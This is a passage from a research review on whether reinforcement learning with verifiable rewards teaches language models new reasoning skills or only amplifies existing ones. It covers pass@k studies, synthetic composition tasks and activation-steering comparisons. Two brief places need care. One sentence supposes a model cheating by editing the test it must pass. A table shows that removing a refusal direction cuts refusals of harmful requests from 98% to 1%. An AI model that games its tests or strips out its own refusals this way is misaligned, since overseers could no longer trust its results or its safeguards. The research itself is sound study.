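The other crossings could still be real, because a test with 1,000 problems and 256 responses each had only a 21% chance of detecting the estimated loss in one of the models. It would have needed about 8,000 problems to reach an 80% chance. Adding more responses to the same problems helps less, because the loss depends on a few per cent of the problems.

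The token limit mattered just as much. DeepScaleR-1.5B was trained with RLVR from a distilled model. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the distilled model's responses were cut off, compared with 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 they crossed visibly but without statistical support. At 32,000, where few responses were cut off, the crossing met the criterion. A short limit can therefore hide what the starting model is able to do.

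Yang then tested four RLVR models on 1,060 competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, choosing problems that avoided overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. All four models started from distilled models. In the table, a lead is the trained model's score minus its starting model's, in percentage points. The last column can be calculated from the two before it, because the lead at 128 attempts is problems gained minus problems lost, divided by 1,060.

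| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Problems lost | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | about 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | about 11 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | about 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | about 21 |

Only the two smaller of the four models had a statistically supported crossing. A problem counts as lost if the starting model solved it at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never did, and as gained if the reverse is true. All four models gained some problems, which the overall declines hide. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance. If a problem's true success rate is 1 in 128 both before and after training, all 128 attempts will fail about 37% of the time.

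Public models differ in their data, training length and starting points, so Yang also trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using the same pool of 8,000 problems. Yang trained four with GRPO, each with different settings, and the fifth with SFT on the 1,405 problems that had reference solutions. Yang then tested all five on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts on the hardest.

The GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model out of 3,000, while the SFT model had solved 24 more. The base model's lead over GRPO is slight, and every GRPO model's confidence band at 4,096 attempts includes zero. Only one of the four crossings met the criterion. The SFT model's lead over the base model is statistically significant at every number of attempts. At a single attempt, though, GRPO improved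 the score by about 23 points and SFT by about 12.

This is a closer comparison than the one with DeepSeek R1's student because the base model and pool of problems are the same. But the SFT model was trained on written solutions that the GRPO models never saw, so its advantage at large k supports the claim that even a small amount of outside text can widen coverage.

### How training loses a problem

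Yang finds that problems with the same starting success rate end up with very different rates after training, so a lost problem does not necessarily mean that the trained model became worse at hard problems in general. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 27 competition problems exactly once in 128 attempts. ProRL-1.5B never solved 44% of these, but its median success rate on the rest was seven times the starting rate. The seven-fold figure exaggerates the split because it leaves out every failure, but the split is still too wide for a single rule such as "hard problems get harder" to describe.

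On the 33 lost problems, the two smaller models almost always finished their reasoning and gave an answer in the right format. More than half of the responses gave the same wrong answer, compared with about a third on hard problems that the models still solved. In half the cases, that answer was the starting model's most common mistake. GRPO can strengthen such a mistake indirectly, when updates on other problems make the model more likely to use its usual approach.

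One lost problem requires counting regions that overlap. The trained model identifies the overlap in its reasoning, the step needed for the correct answer of 179/250, but then returns to the simpler calculation that ignores it. Of 128 responses, 125 end with 89/125. The failure looks more like a strengthened tendency to use the simpler calculation than missing knowledge.

But the tendency was hard to interrupt. Yang took nine problems that ProRL-1.5B persistently failed, gave it the opening of a correct solution written by the starting model, and let it continue. It never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens. It succeeded in 2.3% of attempts when given the first 2,048 tokens, and in 17.2% when given the first 4,096, nearly the whole solution. So a model can retain the pieces of a solution and still fail in any practical number of attempts.

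*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives a simpler account, in which the problems at risk are those that a base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a good chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. Many groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer to such a problem. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems concentrate the model's probability on its usual approaches, so the rare correct approach may vanish before training rewards it.

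Zhou trained Qwen2.5 7B on Omni-MATH with ordinary GRPO and with a modified version. When the base model fails all eight trial attempts at a problem, the modified version uses that problem only to keep the trained model close to the base model. Across three runs, pass@256 on the test problems averaged 68.3% with ordinary GRPO and 73.0% with the modified version, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Zhou claims that the modified version preserves rare solutions, not that it discovers new ones.

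These numbers should be checked before anyone relies on them. Zhou's scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to one decimal place at 1 and 256 attempts on both benchmarks, even though Zhou's run lasted 1,000 updates and theirs lasted 150. Zhou also reports that ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 at-risk problems but only 201 problems in total, which can't both be right if the total includes the at-risk problems. The mechanism is plausible and consistent with Yang's data, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

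### Runs that reach new problems

Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that such experiments stop too early and use too narrow a range of tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group suspected that earlier runs had covered a single domain, such as mathematics, and had ended before real exploration could begin. Liu's group trained ProRL-1.5B for longer and on several domains, and reported new reasoning patterns, but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

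Yang's results only partly support them. On competition mathematics, ProRL-1.5B gained about 11 problems and lost 33, so prolonged and varied training did not prevent a net loss. On two programming benchmarks, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it outperformed its starting model, and the evidence did not support a crossing. A mathematics test can't rule out larger gains in the other domains the model trained on, but the model is not a general counterexample to the crossing.

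Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a reason why gains and losses occur together. Raising a problem's success rate p by a small amount raises its pass@k by that amount multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

For k = 256, the multiplier is about 20 when p is 1%, and less than 10^−12 when p is 1 in 8. If the model has already solved a problem once in eight rollouts, more training on that problem will usually do almost nothing for pass@256. But the update still changes parameters the model uses for other problems and makes the model's usual solutions more dominant. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining.

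They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs. Averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% during the last 15 epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues' longer Omni-MATH runs showed the same pattern. By the end of training, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight rollouts, up from 16%.

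Yuan and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had not solved in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more of the previously solvable problems went unsolved later. A few of the apparent gains would occur even without training, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256.

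Their next experiment is better evidence. They trained separate models, each only on problems that it currently solved a given number of times in eight rollouts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes generally lowered it, and the decline grew with the number of successes.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so it gets no learning signal when all eight responses fail. Yuan and colleagues instead give a failed response a reward of −1 and prevent the average from cancelling it, so each update makes the sampled wrong responses less likely.

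This works only if the model already gives a better answer some meaningful probability. Suppose its usual wrong answer has a probability of 80%, the right answer 2%, and other wrong answers 18%. If training halves the usual wrong answer to 40% and the rest grow in proportion, the right answer rises to 6%. A right answer with a probability of one in a trillion would also triple, but the model would still almost never produce it. Many problems with no success in eight attempts are like the 2% case, since even a problem with a 5% success rate produces eight failures in a row about two thirds of the time. So even this result, which looks most like learning from nothing, may come mainly from making rare solutions more common.

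The full method weights each problem by how much an update could still raise pass@k, estimated from eight rollouts per problem, and leaves out problems with little left to gain. It also reduces the weight of positive rewards. The table compares its pass@256 with that of REINFORCE, a standard method that trains on every problem.

| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
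| Base model | 96.2 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 53.3 |
| REINFORCE | 92.0 | 68.7 | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| Weighted method | 96.6 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 63.3 |

The weighted method avoids almost all of the loss and raises pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points over the base model. The evidence that it widens coverage is weaker. On the three larger benchmarks, its pass@256 is about the same as the base model's, and the ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30.

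### Adding a few outside solutions

Suppressing wrong answers can't teach a model a step it never takes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add such steps with a small amount of teaching. In each round, they sample up to 256 attempts per problem and sort the problems by how soon the first correct answer appears. They select 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and the 10 closest to the 256-attempt cutoff among those it fails to solve. A teacher model writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the student trains on the solutions with SFT, then on problems of suitable difficulty with GRPO.

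The training problems have to suit the model's ability. If nearly all of them are too hard, every rollout fails in almost every group, and the model learns almost nothing from GRPO. Training mostly on easy problems mainly repeats what the model can already do. Cai and colleagues therefore include enough solvable problems and move towards harder ones as the model improves, sorting the problems again before each of the three rounds.

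They tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across models and benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR changed it by an average of −0.5 points, with limited gains in some cases and losses in others. Several of the starting models had already been post-trained, so the result concerns what further training can add, not only what a base model contained.

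Twenty solutions per round are far too few to teach the model each test problem. They could teach it a habit, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, which GRPO then makes more frequent. This resembles the priming experiment with Llama and the Countdown game, where a few demonstrations made a habit common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen. The gain came from teaching and reinforcement learning together, so it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone could have found the new solutions.

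### What separates shrinking from widening

The clearest difference is in which problems the training updates come from. Yuan and colleagues used the same base model and the same MATH problems throughout, and coverage fell or held depending on which problems contributed to the updates. When most updates come from problems that the model already solves, its usual solutions crowd out rarer ones. Stopping early reduces the loss of coverage for the same reason. In one variant of their training, going from 5 passes to 20 lowered pass@256 on Minerva from 79.4% to 77.9% and raised pass@1 from 36.0% to 38.9%.

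The larger gains came from information outside the model. Distillation from DeepSeek R1, SFT on reference solutions, and the 20 teacher solutions per round all widened coverage. These are all forms of post-training, so they count against the general claim that post-training only amplifies what a model already has, though none of them shows reinforcement learning inventing a method by itself.

Training length alone does not explain why the two outcomes differ. Longer training reduced coverage in the single-domain runs, and the case for ProRL depends on combining longer training with a wider range of tasks. An experiment that varied training length and range of tasks separately, from the same starting model, would show which matters.

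Yang found that two RLVR models trained from Qwen2.5 1.5B still led it by 29 and 38 points at 128 attempts, the largest lasting leads in the study. But the base model failed to finish 78% of its responses within the token limit, compared with 2% to 3% for the trained models, so much of their gain may have come from learning to stop and give an answer rather than from being able to solve more problems.

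For reinforcement learning without outside solutions, the remaining evidence that it creates something new is a modest number of problems that models couldn't solve in 128 or 256 attempts before training but could solve afterwards. The model may have had a success rate of 1% or one in a trillion on such a problem before training, and this many attempts is too few to tell which. Experiments on natural mathematics also can't establish what was in the pretraining data. Both difficulties are smaller with invented tasks, where researchers can control which skills a model has before training.

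## Experiments on skills known to be absent beforehand

Public benchmarks can't establish that a skill is new, because nobody knows everything in the pretraining data. Publishing the data would only partly help. A search through several trillion tokens can find a copied exam question, but it could miss the method for solving it, which might appear in a lecture transcript, a forum answer and a code comment that have no phrase in common.

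Researchers have built tasks where they control what the model knows before reinforcement learning starts. Some teach an existing model a set of arbitrary functions, and others train small models from scratch on text they generated themselves. They can then tell whether the model learned a new part, meaning a single operation it could not carry out before even on its own, or a new combination of operations it could already carry out separately. For example, a cyclist who can read a map but has never navigated while riding would need to learn a new combination, while one who can't read a map would need to learn a new part.

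Qu uses this distinction to predict what RLVR will do. If a model has the parts and sometimes produces complete solutions, training should amplify those solutions. If it has the parts but almost never produces a complete solution, the task is "composition-limited", and the model may or may not learn to combine the parts during training. If it lacks the parts, the task is "acquisition-limited", and the model probably needs supervised examples first.

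### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already post-trained. In the first stage, the model solved problems that each used one function, with the function's code in the prompt. The team kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to learn what each name meant.

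In the second stage, the prompts contained only the functions' names. The team divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had therefore learned every function in the test, but had never trained on a combination that included any of them.

For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated characters, and another function adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. If a problem applies them in that order to "tiheass", func_16 gives "tiheas" and the second function gives "tiheassaehit". A model that stops after the first function answers "tiheas", and one that applies them in the wrong order gets "tiheasaehit", which is one letter short. A third function, which replaces vowels with numbers, would turn the correct result into "t3h21ss12h3t".

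The table compares three kinds of second-stage training. In the supervised version, the model repeatedly generated solutions to two-function problems and trained on the correct ones.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Supervised training on two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
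| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on chains of four, from 1% to about 15%, although the model never trained on a chain longer than two. The comparison with supervised training is fairer than most, because both methods trained the model only on its own attempts, not on solutions from a stronger model. But the methods differed both in whether failed attempts affected the updates and in how often the model generated new attempts, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

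On chains of five functions, a model trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs led its starting model by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 points at around 1,000 attempts. In the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues, by contrast, the starting model overtook the trained one as attempts increased. On single functions and pairs, where the starting model already did well with many attempts, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as it usually does. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new skills because they used tasks that the base models could already solve, which left little need to learn any.

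Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kinds of errors the model made. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify answers to three-function problems. Before this second stage, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for instance by working out only one function, and more than a third misread how the functions were nested. Afterward, no answer ignored the combination, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes within a single function. So the model did not improve only by carrying out each step more reliably.

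It is less clear that the model initially lacked the general skill of combining functions, since Llama's pretraining data surely included a lot of code with nested function calls. The first stage then trained the model on 116,000 examples with a single function each, which may have taught it to treat every problem as involving only one. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored behavior that fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with their code in the prompt, would help settle this.

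Some of the functions also leave many strings unchanged. One deletes every character that isn't a letter, and another drops the last character only if the length is odd. A model that ignores such a function can still get the right answer, which makes some long chains easier than they look. The training and test functions may overlap, because three pairs of functions on the list do the same thing under different names.

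### Transfer to another task

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the skill carried over to Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target. They fine-tuned a model on single string functions and the simplest Countdown problems, which use two numbers. The model solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although the reinforcement learning didn't involve Countdown. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs solved about 6% of problems, and the others were near zero.

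A model with the same training on string combinations but no fine-tuning on Countdown failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the ability to combine steps can transfer, but only to a task whose parts the model already knows. The gain at three numbers is large enough to suggest that the model learned something more general than how to nest string functions. It may have learned a tendency to keep working through multi-step problems, which would be easier to acquire than a new method of reasoning.

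### When knowing the parts is not enough

Other researchers have also found that training on the parts alone often fails to teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) describes small networks trained by next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning, on chains of five functions. Each position in a chain can hold one of four functions or do nothing, so there are 5^5 = 3,125 possible chains. Networks trained only on single functions did not learn to combine them, but networks trained on only 30 to 100 of the chains handled all 3,125 almost perfectly.

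*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure with RLVR in mathematics. After training on two skills separately, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably improve performance on the combined tasks.

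*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees more directly with Yuan and colleagues. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. After SFT that included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. When the SFT data contained no chains, reinforcement learning did not improve performance, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

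The difference may come from how hard the first rewarded problems were. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, many of which their model could already solve given enough attempts. The *Select and Improve* experiment started reinforcement learning on chains of at least three parts, which a model that had never seen a chain would rarely solve. Qu's results fit this explanation. Small models that could carry out every part failed to improve when no complete solution appeared during training, but supervised training on a modest number of combinations made reinforcement learning effective.

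It also helps explain why Wang, Li and colleagues' models became able to solve longer problems after training only on single operations. Those models seem to have already known how to chain steps and mainly needed to make fewer mistakes in each one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model usually failed to chain the steps at all, so making each step more accurate helped little.

### Models with known pretraining data

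Researchers don't know everything an instruction-tuned Llama was trained on, a problem they can avoid by pretraining their own models. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on general mathematical text and question-and-answer datasets, mixed in varying proportions. Reinforcement learning then made one way of answering from the mixture dominant and suppressed the others. For instance, if some datasets contained solutions in code and others contained solutions in words, a model might use code for nearly everything after reinforcement learning.

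This is amplification with a known source, and it resembles the increase in Python use that Shao and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But reinforcement learning on GSM8K also improved scores on the harder MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on AIME.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the difficulty of the data. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. Each problem came from a graph of quantities that depend on one another, so they could count the arithmetic operations it required and check every step of a solution. They accepted a final answer only if every step was also correct.

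The models saw problems with 2 to 10 operations in pretraining. The team then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges and tested the resulting models with up to 128 attempts per problem. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but did not raise pass@128, regardless of the range used for training. The base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had little room to improve.

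Harder problems gave a different result. Within 128 attempts, the base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. Training on the 11-to-14 range improved pass@128 on both ranges, by up to 42 points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard mostly sharpened what the model could already do. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the "edge of competence" and recommend training on problems that the model fails in one attempt but solves within many.

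They think this reconciles the earlier studies. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while the gains reported by ProRL and similar work came largely from puzzles that pretraining hardly covers. The explanation is plausible, but the 15-operation problems in these experiments use the same kinds of operation as the 10-operation ones. Greater accuracy at each step could therefore account for much of the gain, because small improvements compound over a long solution.

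### How much exposure a new setting needs

Zhang and colleagues also varied how often a particular setting appeared in the pretraining data. The same calculation can appear as a problem about animals in a zoo or about teachers in schools. They pretrained models on problems with up to 20 operations from setting A, but only the simplest problems from setting B, which had two operations. The share of setting-B problems varied between models and was zero for some. They then trained all the models with reinforcement learning on problems of every length, half from each setting.

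The models did not learn to solve problems from setting B when they had no exposure to it or when its share was 0.1%. A share of 1% was enough for reinforcement learning to succeed even on problems with 20 operations, and it improved pass@128 by up to 60 points. The models with too little exposure could already do the underlying arithmetic in setting A, but they did not learn to apply it in setting B even after practising on about 100,000 problems from that setting.

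This is close to a direct test of whether reinforcement learning can add a missing part, and here it could not. But the 1% threshold shouldn't be taken as a general rule. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% would be about 100 million tokens, far more than the model would need just to learn a few new words. A larger model might learn from much less.

Worked examples can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, a model given supervised training on problems with 11 to 14 operations and then reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than one given reinforcement learning alone.

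### Forward and backward reasoning

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that the form of reasoning matters as well as its length. The researchers pretrained a 107-million-parameter model on short stories about people and objects. A story might describe a red ball passing from Alice to Bob and then to Carol. A deductive question asks who has the ball at the end. An abductive question leaves out one event and asks the model to recover it from what happened before and after. A third kind of question requires the model to infer a rule about family relationships, and a fourth requires it to apply a relationship from one pair of people to another.

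The pretraining stories had one to four events in the relevant chain and few distracting details. The test stories had chains of up to ten events and many more distractions. The team ran GRPO on 15 selections of training data, each covering different combinations of chain length and distraction, and measured the change in pass@128 on every combination.

On combinations that reinforcement learning did not cover, performance on the deductive questions and the two kinds of question about family relationships improved about 50–70% as much as on the combinations it did cover. Performance on the abductive questions got slightly worse on average. Zhu and colleagues suggest that working backwards is harder because the model has to reconstruct the situation on both sides of a missing event and find the step that connects them. This task includes forward reasoning, but getting better at forward reasoning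 did not reliably improve performance on it.

The pattern held in larger models. As model size increased from 51 million to 1.02 billion parameters, single-attempt accuracy rose from 46.6% to 65.5% for deduction and from 20.7% to 33.5% for abduction, but this comparison covered only one selection of training data. The team also ran each selection only once, so differences of a few points between selections could be due to chance.

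### A family of programs with no initial success

In most of the experiments so far, the model sometimes succeeded at the tasks before reinforcement learning began. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for tasks on which it never did. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. A program can remove a symbol from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and send the robot to a different place depending on the colour it removed.

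The team invented a text-based language for these programs, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. They explained its rules in the prompt. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a particular pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The language has no variables, so the program has to move the robot from place to place to keep track of how much of the pattern it has found.

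Qwen3 4B Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 HAS test puzzles. These 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300 at 95% confidence, which is stronger evidence that the skill was absent than 128 failures on a single problem would be. GRPO made no progress when only complete solutions earned a reward, as the sampling limit predicts.

The team then gave partial credit, with a reward equal to the fraction of test cases a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. Then it rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved essentially all the test puzzles.

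Sun and colleagues call this rise "grokking", a term for when networks memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. The number of attempts helps explain the long plateau. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts, so 450 steps produced about 346,000. Even at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, about 35 of these would have been complete solutions. Partial credit may have raised the success rate just enough for training to find a few solutions, each of which made the next more likely.

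Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles had a similar structure. Training on puzzles about other colour patterns led to near-complete success on HAS, while training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not. Partial credit failed on a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND, where the model never produced a complete solution.

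### Which skills transferred

In a separate test of transfer, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem involved one complication, such as gravity, a rotating container or several balls. The table shows how often the trained model's programs passed every test.

| Test problems | Complete solutions |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
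| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Moderately harder | 15–50% |
| Much harder | below 10% |
| Several combinations of two complications | 60–70% |
| Unusual motion, such as perfectly repeating paths | near 0% |

Before training, the model had solved almost none of the combined problems, so it learned to combine these skills without practising the combinations. By contrast, in *OMEGA*, an earlier project by some of the same researchers, the combined mathematics problems mostly remained unsolved. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can, for example, merge the code for gravity with the code for a moving container, whereas a mathematics problem may require a new idea about how two methods fit together.

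They call the last kind of test "transformative" because they think its problems require a different approach from the training problems. *OMEGA* also found accuracy near zero in most of its tests of new solution strategies. Both results show that new strategies did not appear as a by-product of improving at familiar problems. They don't prove that reinforcement learning can't find a new strategy, since the training problems didn't require one.

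### Has reinforcement learning added a new part?

These experiments give good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model combinations it would practically never have produced before training. This worked when the model could already solve simpler versions of the task, or when partial credit gave higher rewards to attempts closer to a solution. It generally failed when neither condition was met.

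There is no comparably clear case of a new part. Yuan and colleagues taught the string functions by supervised training, with the code in the original prompts. Zhang and colleagues' models failed in setting B until pretraining had included its basic problems. The HAS puzzles are the best candidate, but whether they count depends on how we divide the task into parts. The prompt explained every instruction in the language, and Qwen3's training data probably included descriptions of machines that recognise patterns by moving between states. The model may have learned to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language, which would be a new combination.

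In some settings, reinforcement learning can do more than combine existing skills. Yuan and colleagues point out that before language models, researchers used it to train game-playing systems from scratch. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess from random play. When a system plays against itself, one side's win provides a training signal even if both sides play badly, whereas a language model that fails every attempt at a proof gets none. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning could teach a language model both basic skills and how to combine them, but they expect it to be inefficient.

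### Whether a combination is a capability

A new combination of skills can count as a new capability even if the model already had each skill. Long division combines multiplication, subtraction and a rule about where to write the digits, and a pupil who can do all of these may still be unable to divide. Excluding such combinations would rule out most of what people call learning. This report counts a behaviour as created if the starting model could not produce it in a practical number of attempts, and that was the case in several of these experiments.

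Knowing which parts a model has learned also doesn't help much in predicting which combinations it will learn. With 25 functions, there are nearly 10 million possible chains of five. A developer who tested a model on each function separately would not know which of these chains it could follow, or whether reinforcement learning would enable it to follow the rest.

Sometimes the missing skill is knowing when to use a combination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested this by removing from the training data every Countdown problem with a solution of the form A/B + C, along with longer problems built on that form. The base model could already write such expressions, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the other problems, Qwen2.5 1.5B used the form successfully, learning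 the short version before the longer ones. This is amplification if the test is whether the model can write the form, but much closer to creation if the test is whether it can solve those puzzles.

The same distinction would be harder to apply to objectives. A model that can already edit files may learn to cheat by editing the test it is supposed to pass. This is a new combination of skills, but it doesn't show that passing tests has become an objective.

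### Beyond toy tasks

With small models and invented tasks, researchers can tell when a model acquired a skill, but these experiments leave out much of what makes ordinary problems difficult. A string function has an exact definition, and every correct step is available to the checker. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that skills are less clearly separated in real reasoning, and that they have not shown the same effect in mathematics, programming or science. *OMEGA*, whose problems are closer to ordinary mathematics, produced mixed results, which is a reason for caution.

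Toy experiments may underestimate what reinforcement learning can do with a large model. A 100-million-parameter network trained only on word problems has few skills to combine, while a model trained on trillions of tokens has many, including some its developers have never tested. The large model may therefore less often need a skill it lacks. The numerical results, such as the 1% exposure threshold or the 450-step plateau, probably depend on the particular model and task.

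Zhu and colleagues also found that much larger models did better at deduction than at abduction. They gave publicly available models three examples of each kind of question and tested them on the same stories. GPT-5.4 scored 83% on deduction and 27% on abduction, and Kimi K2.6 scored 83% and 26%. These scores are not directly comparable with the small models' scores, because only the small models had trained on these stories. The test also doesn't show whether the large models' weakness at abduction came from pretraining or post-training.

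## What changes inside the network

The experiments so far mostly measured what a model wrote. Researchers can also compare the internals of a base model and its post-trained version. Post-training normally keeps the same layers and number of parameters, so each component in one version has a counterpart in the other.

For each token in a text, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, often corresponds to a direction in that space. Researchers find the direction by averaging the activations over examples with the property and subtracting the average over examples without it.

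They can then "steer" the model by adding the direction v to its activations h:

h′ = h + λv

where λ sets the strength. They can also remove the direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it. If adding it makes a behaviour more frequent and removing it makes the behaviour rarer, the direction helps to cause the behaviour. The next step is to check whether the base model has the same direction, and what steering with it does there.

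Early work mostly found that fine-tuning reused what was already there. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small networks with known skills, such as counting how often a symbol appears in a string. Fine-tuning usually left the old skill in place and added a small, localised change, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could restore the old skill. Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how language models keep track of the things a text mentions. The models used largely the same circuit (a group of connected components) for this before and after fine-tuning on mathematics and other tasks, but the fine-tuned models were better at handling the positional information the circuit uses.

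### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and they compared three versions of each: the base model, the model after SFT alone, and the official Instruct model.

To locate factual knowledge, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They saved the model's activations on the true statement, then ran the model on the false one and swapped in one saved activation at a time. If a swap moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that layer and token carried relevant knowledge. For the Llama models, maps of these effects across layers and tokens were nearly the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.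 But the maps are coarse, because the researchers set the lower half of the values to zero and rounded the rest. At individual positions, the values before and after post-training still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team then swapped activations between models. The base model's activations almost always worked in the post-trained models, but the post-trained models' activations often failed in the base model. The post-trained models could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but they had also developed some that the base model could not use.

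Post-training barely changed the model's direction for truth. On six sets of statements, a probe built from the base model's activations and one built from the Instruct model's differed by less than 4 percentage points in how accurately they classified the Instruct model's activations. Steering with either model's direction flipped the Instruct model's true-or-false answers about equally well.

The results for refusal were different. The team looked for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't". The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 100 requests of each type.

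| Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, although the base model could already refuse. Without steering, it refused 21% of the harmful requests, and adding its own direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. The base model's direction partly worked in the SFT model, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, but removing it did not reduce refusals of harmful ones.

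Transfer from an instruction-tuned model to its base model works better. Du and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others in which the refusal direction from an instruction-tuned model also made the base model refuse. The base model's later layers must already have been able to turn that direction into a refusal. The model seems to have lacked a reliable link from harmful requests to the direction. This fits the earlier finding that retraining only Llama 2's output layer was enough to make it refuse dangerous requests.

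Post-trained models also tend to be more confident in their answers than base models, but the cause remains unknown. Du and colleagues found largely the same "entropy neurons", with similar properties, in both versions. These neurons sharpen or flatten the probabilities of the next token without changing their order, much as temperature does, so a change in them could have explained the extra confidence.

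### A direction that gained a new effect

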